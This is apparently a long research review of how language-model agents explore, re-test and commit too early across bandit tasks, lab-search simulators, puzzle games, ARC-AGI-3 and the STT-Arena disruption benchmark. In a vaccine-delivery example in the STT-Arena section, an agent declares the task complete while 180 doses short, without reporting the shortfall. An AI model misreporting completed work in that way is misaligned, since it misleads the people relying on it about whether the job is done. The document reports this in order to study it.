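In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in a game with two planets, X and Y. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 rounds. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first.

In one version, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. With randomness turned off, DeepSeek chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds in 97% of its runs. Gemini-2.5 did so in 95% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After a round without a reward, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time. Staying with one planet did not reduce their expected reward because the planets were equally good, but the models had not collected enough information to establish that.

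In the other version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. With randomness off, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. At the better settings they averaged 73 to 74 rewards, against 75 for always choosing X. Lai and Robbins's long-run bound suggests that an agent that had to learn which planet was better would lose about 4 rewards in 100 rounds. These models lost 1 or 2, probably because they almost always visited X first and X was the better planet. The experiment had no version in which Y was better, so it can't show how often this habit would keep them on the worse planet.

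Wang and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its answer. Suppose the odds of a model picking X over Y are 99 to 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of those odds, so they fall to about 10 to 1 and the model picks Y in 9% of rounds instead of 1%. That rate is the same whether the model has picked Y twice or fifty times, whereas useful exploration falls as evidence builds up.

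The results fit this explanation. At a temperature of 2, Gemini-2.5 left a planet after 32% of its wins and 51% of its losses, and its average reward in the unequal game fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, which were about 2% of the total. But two invalid answers in 100 rounds can directly account for at most two of the 24 lost rewards, so most of the fall must have come from pointless switching.

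Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices and concluded that the LLMs learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. The fit probably understates how persistent the LLMs are, because it capped the parameter for deterministic choice at 5 and nearly every estimate reached that cap. Even at 5, an agent that values one planet at 0.25 and the other at 0 would pick the better one only 78% of the time. The LLMs stayed with the same planet far more often than that, so they may simply repeat their last answer, a tendency that the researchers suggest adding to future models.

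### Delegating to a peer

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026), LLM agents delegated each arithmetic question to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds, and before every choice they saw how often they had used each peer and how well it had done. The agents usually settled on one peer, and in many runs they settled on the worse one. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm facing the same choice usually favoured the better peer but kept trying both.

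Ending up with the worse peer is only weak evidence of error here, because the peers are hard to tell apart. An agent that compared the peers' average results would favour the worse one in about 40% of runs after three trials of each, and in about 24% after 25 trials of each. The stronger evidence is that the LLM agents committed after a few rounds, when their choice was little better than a guess, and then stopped trying the other peer.

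GPT-5 behaved similarly in a harder test, in which four different models helped each other answer science questions. It consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the most useful peer, but GPT-5 hardly tried the others, so it had little basis for comparison.

In another test, ten Qwen2.5-7B agents each held one document, and the useful documents moved to different agents from question to question. Sticking with any one peer was therefore a mistake. The agents did worse than random selection, although their prompts told them to balance exploration and exploitation. An upper-confidence-bound method that chose peers for them did much better.

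### Agents that test too much

In all these experiments, repeating a choice also collects its reward. In *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026), agents receive no reward while they search for a good protein variant in a simulated laboratory called Wellocate. Each of the 160,000 candidates is a string of four letters. An agent has 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and can use each one to test a new variant or re-test an old one. A reading is typically off by about 7%. At the end, the agent names one variant, and the researchers score it by its true value.

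The simulator uses one generated landscape and two built from real protein data with scrambled names, so that models cannot answer from memory. The researchers compared five LLMs with simple scripted strategies. One of these, the guessing rule, tries one-letter changes to its best variant and re-tests that variant a fixed number of times per round. The best possible score is 8.76 on each landscape. The table gives results for the generated landscape and for GB1, one of the real proteins:

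| Agent | Re-tests, generated | Final pick, generated | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the generated landscape, a more sophisticated rule used 38% of its measurements for re-tests and picked a slightly better variant than the guessing rule. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.7 re-tested too much, Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little, and GPT-6.1 Sol was just above the sensible range. However, the five models' final picks on this landscape were nearly equally good, and DeepSeek's was the best. The harm from excessive re-testing is much clearer on GB1, where DeepSeek used its 60 measurements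 on an average of only 2.4 different variants and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3.9.

These agents gathered plenty of information, but only about a few variants. Measuring the same variant again makes the estimate of its value more certain but doesn't show whether a better variant exists. In this sense, the agents both tested too much and committed too early.

The three models used half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests even when the simulator gave exact readings and a second reading could add no information, so caution about noise doesn't explain the re-testing. Adding either a running summary of past results or a note on how the landscape worked changed this share by at most five percentage points. Adding a list of ten untried variants cut it sharply in all three models. On GB1, the list also improved the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek by more than 3 points.

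The models apparently ran out of promising new variants to try. Only 7% of variants work, and the simulator rejects orders for the rest, so most of the new ones they tried failed. LLMs can suggest good options when the options have meaningful names, but the variants here are scrambled letters. In an experiment by Harris and Slivkins, a bandit algorithm collected about 29% more reward when it chose among ten films suggested by Mistral-7B, a small open model, than among ten random films.

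Gemini 3.1 Pro explored widely but relied on single readings. In 78% of its campaigns on the generated landscape, it had measured its final pick only once. On average, that pick was 0.38 below the best variant it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the guessing rule. When the researchers replayed these campaigns and used the last round to re-test the top three candidates, they recovered only about a quarter of the loss. By then, dozens of variants had a single reading, and four more measurements could check only a few of them.

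How much re-testing is worthwhile depends on how close together the best options are relative to the noise. On the generated landscape, the ten best variants span about a third of the noise's standard deviation, so a single reading often puts them in the wrong order. On GB1, the ten best span almost three standard deviations, and re-testing becomes worthwhile only when the noise is about eight times as large.

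### Changing beliefs without exploring

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (September 2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues tested whether LLMs cling to what they believed before an experiment. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 searched seven datasets of proteins, chemical reactions and materials for the best candidate. They chose candidates in batches and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next.

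A separate LLM tracked each model's beliefs by reading its reasoning and estimating how likely the model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. A rational agent should not be able to predict the direction in which new data will move its beliefs. If its 80% beliefs usually fall to 60% after the next batch, it overreacted to earlier data and should have held those beliefs less strongly. In an entrenched agent, strong beliefs tend to grow stronger. The researchers corrected for errors in measuring beliefs, which can look like overreaction because an estimate that is too high will tend to fall next time.

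All five models overreacted, and their beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones, so early results largely replaced their prior knowledge. The study found no sign that those prior beliefs were entrenched.

Stated intentions to explore also appeared in 92% of the models' reasoning traces. But the strength of these statements was unrelated to how unusual the models' choices were, and only weakly related to how much new search space the choices covered. The models picked candidates very similar to those already in the prompt. Only one of the statistical methods tested picked candidates closer to those in the prompt, and it works by changing a single feature of the best candidate so far.

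These findings are compatible because a belief about which candidate is best differs from a decision about where to look next. Suppose a chemist's agent can choose among twelve ligands, which are molecules that help a reaction along. It starts out favouring ligand 3, but ligand 7 gives a good result in the first batch. The agent immediately drops ligand 3, tries ligand 7 with a new solvent and then at a new temperature, and calls this exploration. Its beliefs have changed a great deal, yet it has learned nothing about the ligands it hasn't tried. A greedy bandit agent gets stuck in the same way. Overreaction can make this worse if the agent redirects its search because of one lucky result.

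This also differs from what Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma 2, which calculated that it should try a new button and then didn't press it. The models in the biochemical study followed through on their plans to explore, but chose candidates that would yield little information. Telling them to explore more changed none of the measures of exploration. A statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate partly helped. When Akke and colleagues kept the tool but removed past results from the prompt, the models chose candidates about as uncertain as those Thompson sampling picks. This suggests that seeing past results was biasing the models towards familiar candidates.

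More exploration did not reliably improve the results, though. Removing the history helped on some datasets and hurt on others. In the standard setup, the models searched narrowly but still beat the best statistical method on two datasets. They did worse than it on the rest. Searching near known good candidates can work well when good candidates are close together.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

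The best recent result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which used more realistic tasks to test how well models choose experiments in AI research. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, allows 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model under test proposes an experiment, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the results before proposing the next one. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits, and compared each model with the best human attempt.

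They measure efficiency by how much computation it takes to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model reaches the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This October 2026 result shows that a current model can choose experiments very well, but it does not contradict the other studies, because the conditions were so different:

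| | Wellocate | Biochemical study | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the best of 160,000 coded variants | Find the best molecule, reaction or material | Improve an AI system |
| Budget | 60 measurements | 30 to 100 measurements | 40 processor hours |
| Models | Five, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Five, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 | Twenty, including Opus 5.5 |
| Tools | None | None, or one statistical tool | Files, notes, the internet and a second model that codes |
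| Compared with | Scripted strategies | Statistical methods | The best human expert on each task |

The difference in models probably matters a lot. In the same test, Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.7 used in Wellocate, was only 84% as efficient as the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The tasks also suited the models. Experiments in AI research have meaningful names and a large literature, so a model can think of plausible things to try. Every task gave quick scores with little noise, which reduces the need for repeated measurements. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The human experts had worked with the scores visible, so 0.54 probably understates how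 the model would compare with them under the same conditions.

The agents' tools may also explain some of the gap. In Wellocate, each round was a fresh call with only the history in the prompt, whereas the TasteVal agents could keep notes and look up earlier work. Dividing the work between two models seems to matter less, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote and ran its own code, with an efficiency of 0.80.

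The models beat the experts, but their policies may not have been ideal, since nobody knows the best policy for these tasks. The transcripts point to one weakness that also appeared in Wellocate. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong model from 2026, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was real. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, except when the code had a bug.

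More thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to generate at least 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text, before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It then often wrote down a numerical prediction for the result and conditions for stopping the experiment early, which act as triggers for reconsideration. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the improvement is uncertain because the interval ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

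## Experiments in unfamiliar environments with hidden facts

In most real tasks, an agent has to discover its options, and some appear only after it has tried others, unlike in a bandit problem, where it knows them all from the start. Several groups have built puzzles and games with this property. The hidden facts stay fixed, so an agent that does poorly either looked in the wrong places or made poor use of what it found.

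### Searches with planted traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on three search problems, each with a limited number of queries and with traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early. Only the best solution found counts, so trying a bad one uses up a query but does no other harm.

In HillSearch, the model chooses a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven decoy hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak that reaches 20. A model that keeps climbing the first hill it finds will probably miss the peak.

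TreeSearch hides a reward at each of 772 points in a branching tree, and the model can query only points next to ones it has already visited. Rewards along the trap branches rise quickly at first and then barely improve, while rewards along the good branches start low and keep rising. The trap branches are also longer, so a model that follows one to the end has fewer queries left for the others.

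In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which is met only when four particular switches are all set correctly. Getting three of them right earns nothing, and no other condition involves those switches. A model that changes one or two switches at a time to improve its score therefore gets no hint about where most of the points are. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the condition, so 24 random settings would meet it at least once about 79% of the time.

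The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long. The one for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range, and the rest near the best point so far. The table shows average scores with 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible:

| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
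| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini with more reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 scored 0.72 on HillSearch, about what it would score if it found the narrow peak in nearly two-thirds of its runs and settled for a decoy in the rest. In one failed run, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries across the range and then made the other 42 close to hills it had already found. When given more queries, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini improved their scores much less than the simple programs did.

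GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to minimal, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform if it reasoned before each query. More reasoning might not help, since GPT-5-mini did worse on all three tasks with more of it. The researchers also designed both the traps and the programs, which may make the programs unusually well suited to these tasks. Still, a model's own list of queries is enough to show that half the range is untested, and the model could try a point there without being told about the traps.

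### Splitting the budget and rewriting the history

JafariRaviz and colleagues then divided the 48 queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. This can't beat the best possible single run, because one run could make all the same queries. It helped most of the models anyway. GPT-5's scores were:

| Runs | Queries per run | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
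| 1 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Splitting a run's budget across several shorter runs helps when the later queries in a run add little. Suppose a run's chance of success grows with the square root of its budget, and a full run succeeds 40% of the time. A half-length run then succeeds 28% of the time, and at least one of two such runs succeeds 49% of the time. With four quarter-length runs, at least one succeeds 59% of the time. But if a full run succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of two half-length runs succeeds only 87% of the time. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that under a rule of this kind, splitting helps only while the chance of success is low enough.

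A program that guessed at random would gain nothing from splitting, since its guesses don't depend on earlier ones. GPT-5's large gain on TreeSearch therefore suggests its first choices were restricting its later ones. A new run has no record of the branch the previous run followed, so it may enter a different branch.

The researchers also tried replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals, though only with Qwen2.5-7B. With six summaries in a run, its score on HillSearch rose from 0.33 to 0.62. With four, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch.

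These summaries contained no new facts, but they included analysis that the model would otherwise have had to do itself. The HillSearch summary sorted the queried points, listed the largest gaps between them, and included a question about whether the search was stuck near a local peak. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the shorter history and how much from seeing the gaps. In *Explore or Confirm?*, a list of untried variants had a similar effect on models that kept re-testing old ones, so the list of gaps probably matters.

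### Telling the two errors apart

An agent can score low because it failed to find a good option or because it found one and failed to use it, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) separates these losses by calculating what a perfect planner could have earned with the agent's knowledge. Suppose the best route through a set of rooms collects 20 points, the best route using only what the agent has seen collects 14, and the agent collects 11. The agent lost 6 points because it hadn't seen enough and 3 because it didn't make the best use of what it had seen.

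In their final attempts at one set of tasks, two models from 2024, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, missed 43% and 38% of the possible reward, respectively. Missing knowledge accounted for only about 6 percentage points of o1-mini's loss but 29 of Claude's. The agents had instructions to gather information, so o1-mini may have passed up rewards because it was still exploring.

This method requires a perfect planner for every environment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, instead look for moves that no sensible strategy would include. Their agents move around a grid one cell at a time and learn what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells contain tasks, and some tasks can be completed only after others. The agent wins by completing a final goal. Tasks have random names such as D7UX, so a model can't guess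 their order from general knowledge.

At each step, the researchers work out which destinations would be useful given what the agent has seen:

| What the agent knows | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready to complete | Unvisited cells | An exploration error |
| The final goal is ready | The goal | An exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | Those tasks | An exploitation error |
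| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Either | Both |

A move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any useful destination. This test alone misses an agent that goes back and forth between two destinations. Suppose an agent has just completed a task in the middle of a corridor and no other task is ready. It has already visited the cells directly above and below, but not the cell beyond each. The agent goes up one cell, back to the middle, down one cell and back to the middle. None of these moves is an error under the test, because each brings the agent closer to one of the unvisited cells, but the agent has learned nothing.

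Park and colleagues therefore keep a second score, which restarts whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task. It counts closed loops, third and later trips along the same passage, and third and later visits to the same cell. In the corridor, the fourth move brings the agent to the middle cell for the third time, so the score rises from 0 to 1 and the move counts as an exploration error. Going up again would be another error, because it would be the agent's third trip along that passage. If both ends had held tasks that were ready, with nothing left to explore, the same moves would have been exploitation errors.

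The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A linear fit using the logarithm of each model's exploration error rate explained about 95% of the variation in success rate (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors explained less than 1% (R² = 0.006).

Part of this relationship follows from the design, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. A lost agent also keeps wandering until its moves run out, which probably adds to its exploration errors. The result shows that weak models usually failed by not finding things, but it doesn't establish that exploration matters more than execution in other kinds of work.

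Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in 100% of runs. In the second half, Opus usually headed straight for its target, while Gemini kept entering new cells on the way. In one case Opus took a route through familiar cells when an equally short one through new cells would have given it more information, though it turned out not to need any.

The measure also doesn't detect premature commitment directly. The errors it counts are closer to losing track than to settling on the wrong theory. When tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain, moving toward either doesn't count as an error, so an agent could follow a poor plan to the end by the shortest path and get a perfect score. Park and colleagues accept this because judging such choices would require knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

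Better record-keeping fixed much of the problem. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, an automatic list of the cells it had visited, the cells it could visit next and the tasks that were ready. Although everything on the list was already in the model's history, its success rate rose from 63% to 93% and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053.

Meaningful names had mixed effects. When the tasks were named after steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rose from 15% to 45% of 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, making fewer exploitation errors but more exploration errors, so the familiar names may have encouraged it to act before exploring.

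### Finding new combinations

In the video game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines elements two at a time to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. The full game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about 1.3%) produce anything. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared five language models with records from 29,493 human players. People discovered 42 elements on average and GPT-4o found 35, while o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024, found 177.

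Pan and colleagues examined two reasons for choosing an element. One is uncertainty, which they measure as √(log *T*/(*t* + 1)) for an element used *t* times in *T* trials, much like the bonus in upper-confidence-bound methods. After 100 trials, this is 2.1 for an unused element and 0.7 for one used nine times. The other is *empowerment*, the number of further discoveries an element makes possible. Combining "human" with other elements leads to 83 new ones, while combining "alien" leads to only one.

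People considered both how uncertain they were about an element and what it might lead to. Most of the models chose mainly by uncertainty, so they tried neglected elements while giving little weight to what those might lead to. This differs from the greedy behaviour of models in bandit experiments. A model can keep trying new things and still explore badly if the things it picks don't lead to anything further.

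A language model processes text through a series of layers, each building on the one before. Pan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into simpler components, to check which layers contained information about uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choice. Uncertainty and the choice appeared in early layers, and empowerment in later ones. The researchers conclude that the models "think too fast", because the choice forms before empowerment can affect it.

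This explanation is plausible for a model that answers immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for each new piece of text, so information from the late layers can influence the next sentence and eventually the choice. The written reasoning fits this account, since GPT-4o's was short, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly revisited possible combinations and past attempts. But nobody outside OpenAI could check whether o1 succeeded for this reason, because that requires access to the model's internal activity, which OpenAI does not provide.

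Another possibility is that o1 reproduced some of the answers from its training data. Little Alchemy 2 is a published game, and lists of its recipes are easy to find online.

### Games that no model has seen

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 20 invented text games with strange rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't. Players must discover the rules by acting, and they play each game five or ten times so they can use what they learn.

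The table gives each player's highest score in each game, averaged over the 20 games. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible result in most of the games and an estimate in the others. A harness is the program that runs the agent's loop and manages its tools and memory.

| Player | Harness | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | None | 84.3 |
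| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 80.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 |
| Average person | None | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 34.0 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top people beat every agent, but they picked those people after seeing the scores. The top people's score of 84.3 uses the best performer in each game, out of 21 to 30 participants, while the agents' scores are averages over three attempts per game. Most of the agents did far better than the average participant. The participants were college students who couldn't use code, while the OpenCode agents could write programs to test their theories.

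The transcripts are more informative about commitment. In GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. After one high-level combination failed, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should never combine gems of that level. From then on it treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791. One failure was weak evidence for a rule covering every combination at that level, and following the rule kept the agent from collecting the evidence that would have refuted it.

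EvoTest, a memory system that rewrites the agent's instructions after each game, made this kind of mistake harder to undo. After one failed combination of jade and opal, the new instructions prohibited any combination above the lowest level. The agent's score levelled off at 83.

Li and colleagues suggest that keeping full records works better than turning them into rules, because the agent can go back to the original evidence. With the model Kimi K3, full records beat the other memory methods they tested. But with Opus 5, EvoTest reached a higher average peak (66.1) than full records (60.9).

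A summary's effect on exploration seems to depend on what it leaves out. The HillSearch summaries listed every result and what the model hadn't tried, and they made it explore more. EvoTest's instructions turned one result into a general prohibition, and the agent explored less. The import agent would benefit from the note "two logs show parser errors; login not tested", but the note "the file format changed" would leave out the most useful check, which is testing the login.

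People may also be more willing to change strategy. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, Li and colleagues compared the three best human players of each game with Opus 5 agents that used various memory methods. Consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical actions. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

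People sometimes stop investigating too. In Model Auditor, a game about predicting the outputs of a hidden machine, one of the two best players ran 40 tests in the first attempt, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth, and none in the fifth. Opus 5, which did well in this game, used a program to fit a model of the machine, and in one run it also checked whether any other model would fit the same data.

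### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small visual games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Models are scored on how many actions they take compared with a human baseline, so aimless testing lowers the score. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public.

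When ARC Prize released its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best models could hardly play it. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* lists scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are the two models that solved all of Park and colleagues' grids, which came with a written explanation of the aim and the rules. ARC-AGI-3 had no such explanation, so finding a task on a map is evidently much easier than finding out what the task is.

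The scores then rose within eight months:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup. By then, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72%. Some smaller models from the same autumn scored far lower, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

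The two setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps its private reasoning from earlier steps and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the benchmark's software deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it eventually lost the record of its oldest actions as well.

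Some people might regard this as special treatment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark.

Memory made a bigger difference than extra thinking for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none, and 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning at maximum. So some of what looked like poor exploration in earlier models was probably forgetting. An agent that can't remember why it rejected an idea may try it again, or may keep following a plan after forgetting the reasons for it.

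In the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that acted on a wrong theory for long would have used far more. Strong models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly and recover from wrong guesses without wasting many actions, so broad claims that language models can't explore are out of date.

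In a separate test that let it write code, GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with moving guards. It built a program to predict what would happen next, then used another to check the predictions against what it saw. This habit suggests how it recovers from wrong theories. An agent should reconsider when its predictions don't match what it observes, because the mismatch shows that its theory is wrong even if its current plan hasn't failed yet.

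However, ARC-AGI-3 leaves out the conditions under which premature commitment is hardest to notice. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed goals and deterministic rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so an unexpected result can't be noise. The software also shows the current level after every action, so a player who stays on the same level because of a wrong theory can see that something is missing.

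A decoy hill gives no such signal, because its height looks like success when the model has no information about a higher peak. GemForge presents the same difficulty, since a plan worth 426 points works every time. GPT-6 Astra's average peak of 76.2 on Learn2Play Bench, against 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, is consistent with this, although the two benchmarks differ in many ways. An import agent is in the harder position when its new parser loads most of the supplier's records and nothing reports that the rest are missing.

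## Experiments in which the facts change during the task

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay fixed, so a player who works them out can rely on them to the end. In ordinary work, however, the world may change during the task, an agent's initial assumption may prove false, or a tool may fail, sometimes by returning a wrong answer that looks normal. In 2026, researchers built several benchmarks that each cause one of these problems on purpose and record what the agent does next.

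To recover, an agent has to notice that something doesn't fit, find the cause, revise its plan, and check that the new plan achieved the goal.

### One delivery in four steps

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which an agent had to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic before 15:00. The doses were to come from a warehouse called North, with another called East as a fallback. The agent found 500 doses at North, reserved them and sent a vehicle. North's cooling system then failed, which put its doses in quarantine, released the reservation and cancelled the vehicle.

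| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Notice the discrepancy | Saw the cancellation and recognised that something had disrupted the delivery |
| Find the cause | Made no recorded query about it and went straight to the fallback |
| Revise the plan | Found 320 doses at East, reserved them and sent a second vehicle, due at 14:35 |
| Check the result | Took the successful dispatch as success and declared the task complete, 180 doses short |

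Skipping the second step did no harm here because the task already included a fallback that avoided the problem. But if a closed road near the clinic had stopped the first vehicle, it might have stopped the second one too.

Hui and colleagues classify this run as a missing check, but it could equally count as a poor revision. The agent needed no new observation to see that 320 is less than 500, since both numbers were in its context when it made the new plan. A third warehouse had 200 doses, enough to cover the gap. The agent might reasonably have thought it could use only the two warehouses in its instructions, but then it should have reported the shortfall.

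### When the world changes

STT-Arena contains 227 tasks in simulated settings such as delivery networks and booking systems. Each task has a hidden event that happens when the run reaches a certain state, time or place. The event changes the world or takes away a tool, and the researchers confirmed in advance that it breaks the original plan. The agent receives the user's request but no warning of the event. It can ask a simulated user questions and has at most 50 turns. Programs then check the final state against a list of requirements. In 30 of the tasks, the event makes success impossible, and the agent passes if it recognises this and tells the user.

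The table gives average success rates over three runs:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 31% | 24% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 30% | 24% | 52% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 30% | 21% | 52% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 28% | 16% | 63% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 13% | 12% | 31% | 20% |

The best model failed 58% of the easy tasks, which need at most one corrective action. Extra attempts helped, but even when one success in eight tries counted as solving a task, the best model solved fewer than half.

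These scores mix skill at the basic task with skill at adapting to a change. When the researchers removed the events and rewrote the requirements to match, all four models they tested did better, and the models' ranking changed. The impossible tasks also make the scores harder to interpret, because an agent that gives up easily will do well on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest score on those tasks but solved only 27% of the others, compared with 33% for Opus.

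Models did relatively well when a deadline expired, something they needed had moved, or demand shifted resources elsewhere. They did worst when priorities changed, a route closed, or one failure caused others, such as a hub outage that disrupted stock at regional warehouses.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and identified three recurring failures: acting on an outdated picture of the world, misdiagnosing the cause of a problem, and stopping after one local success. They describe the first as dominant but give no counts for any of the three.

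In a flight-booking example, the agent noticed a failure but misdiagnosed it. It had planned a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule required the passenger to have a transit visa. The booking tool rejected the request because the passenger was ineligible for that route. The agent took this for a formatting problem and retried with different versions of the passenger and flight numbers. It then blamed a temporary problem with seat availability. It never found the cause, and finally switched to a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

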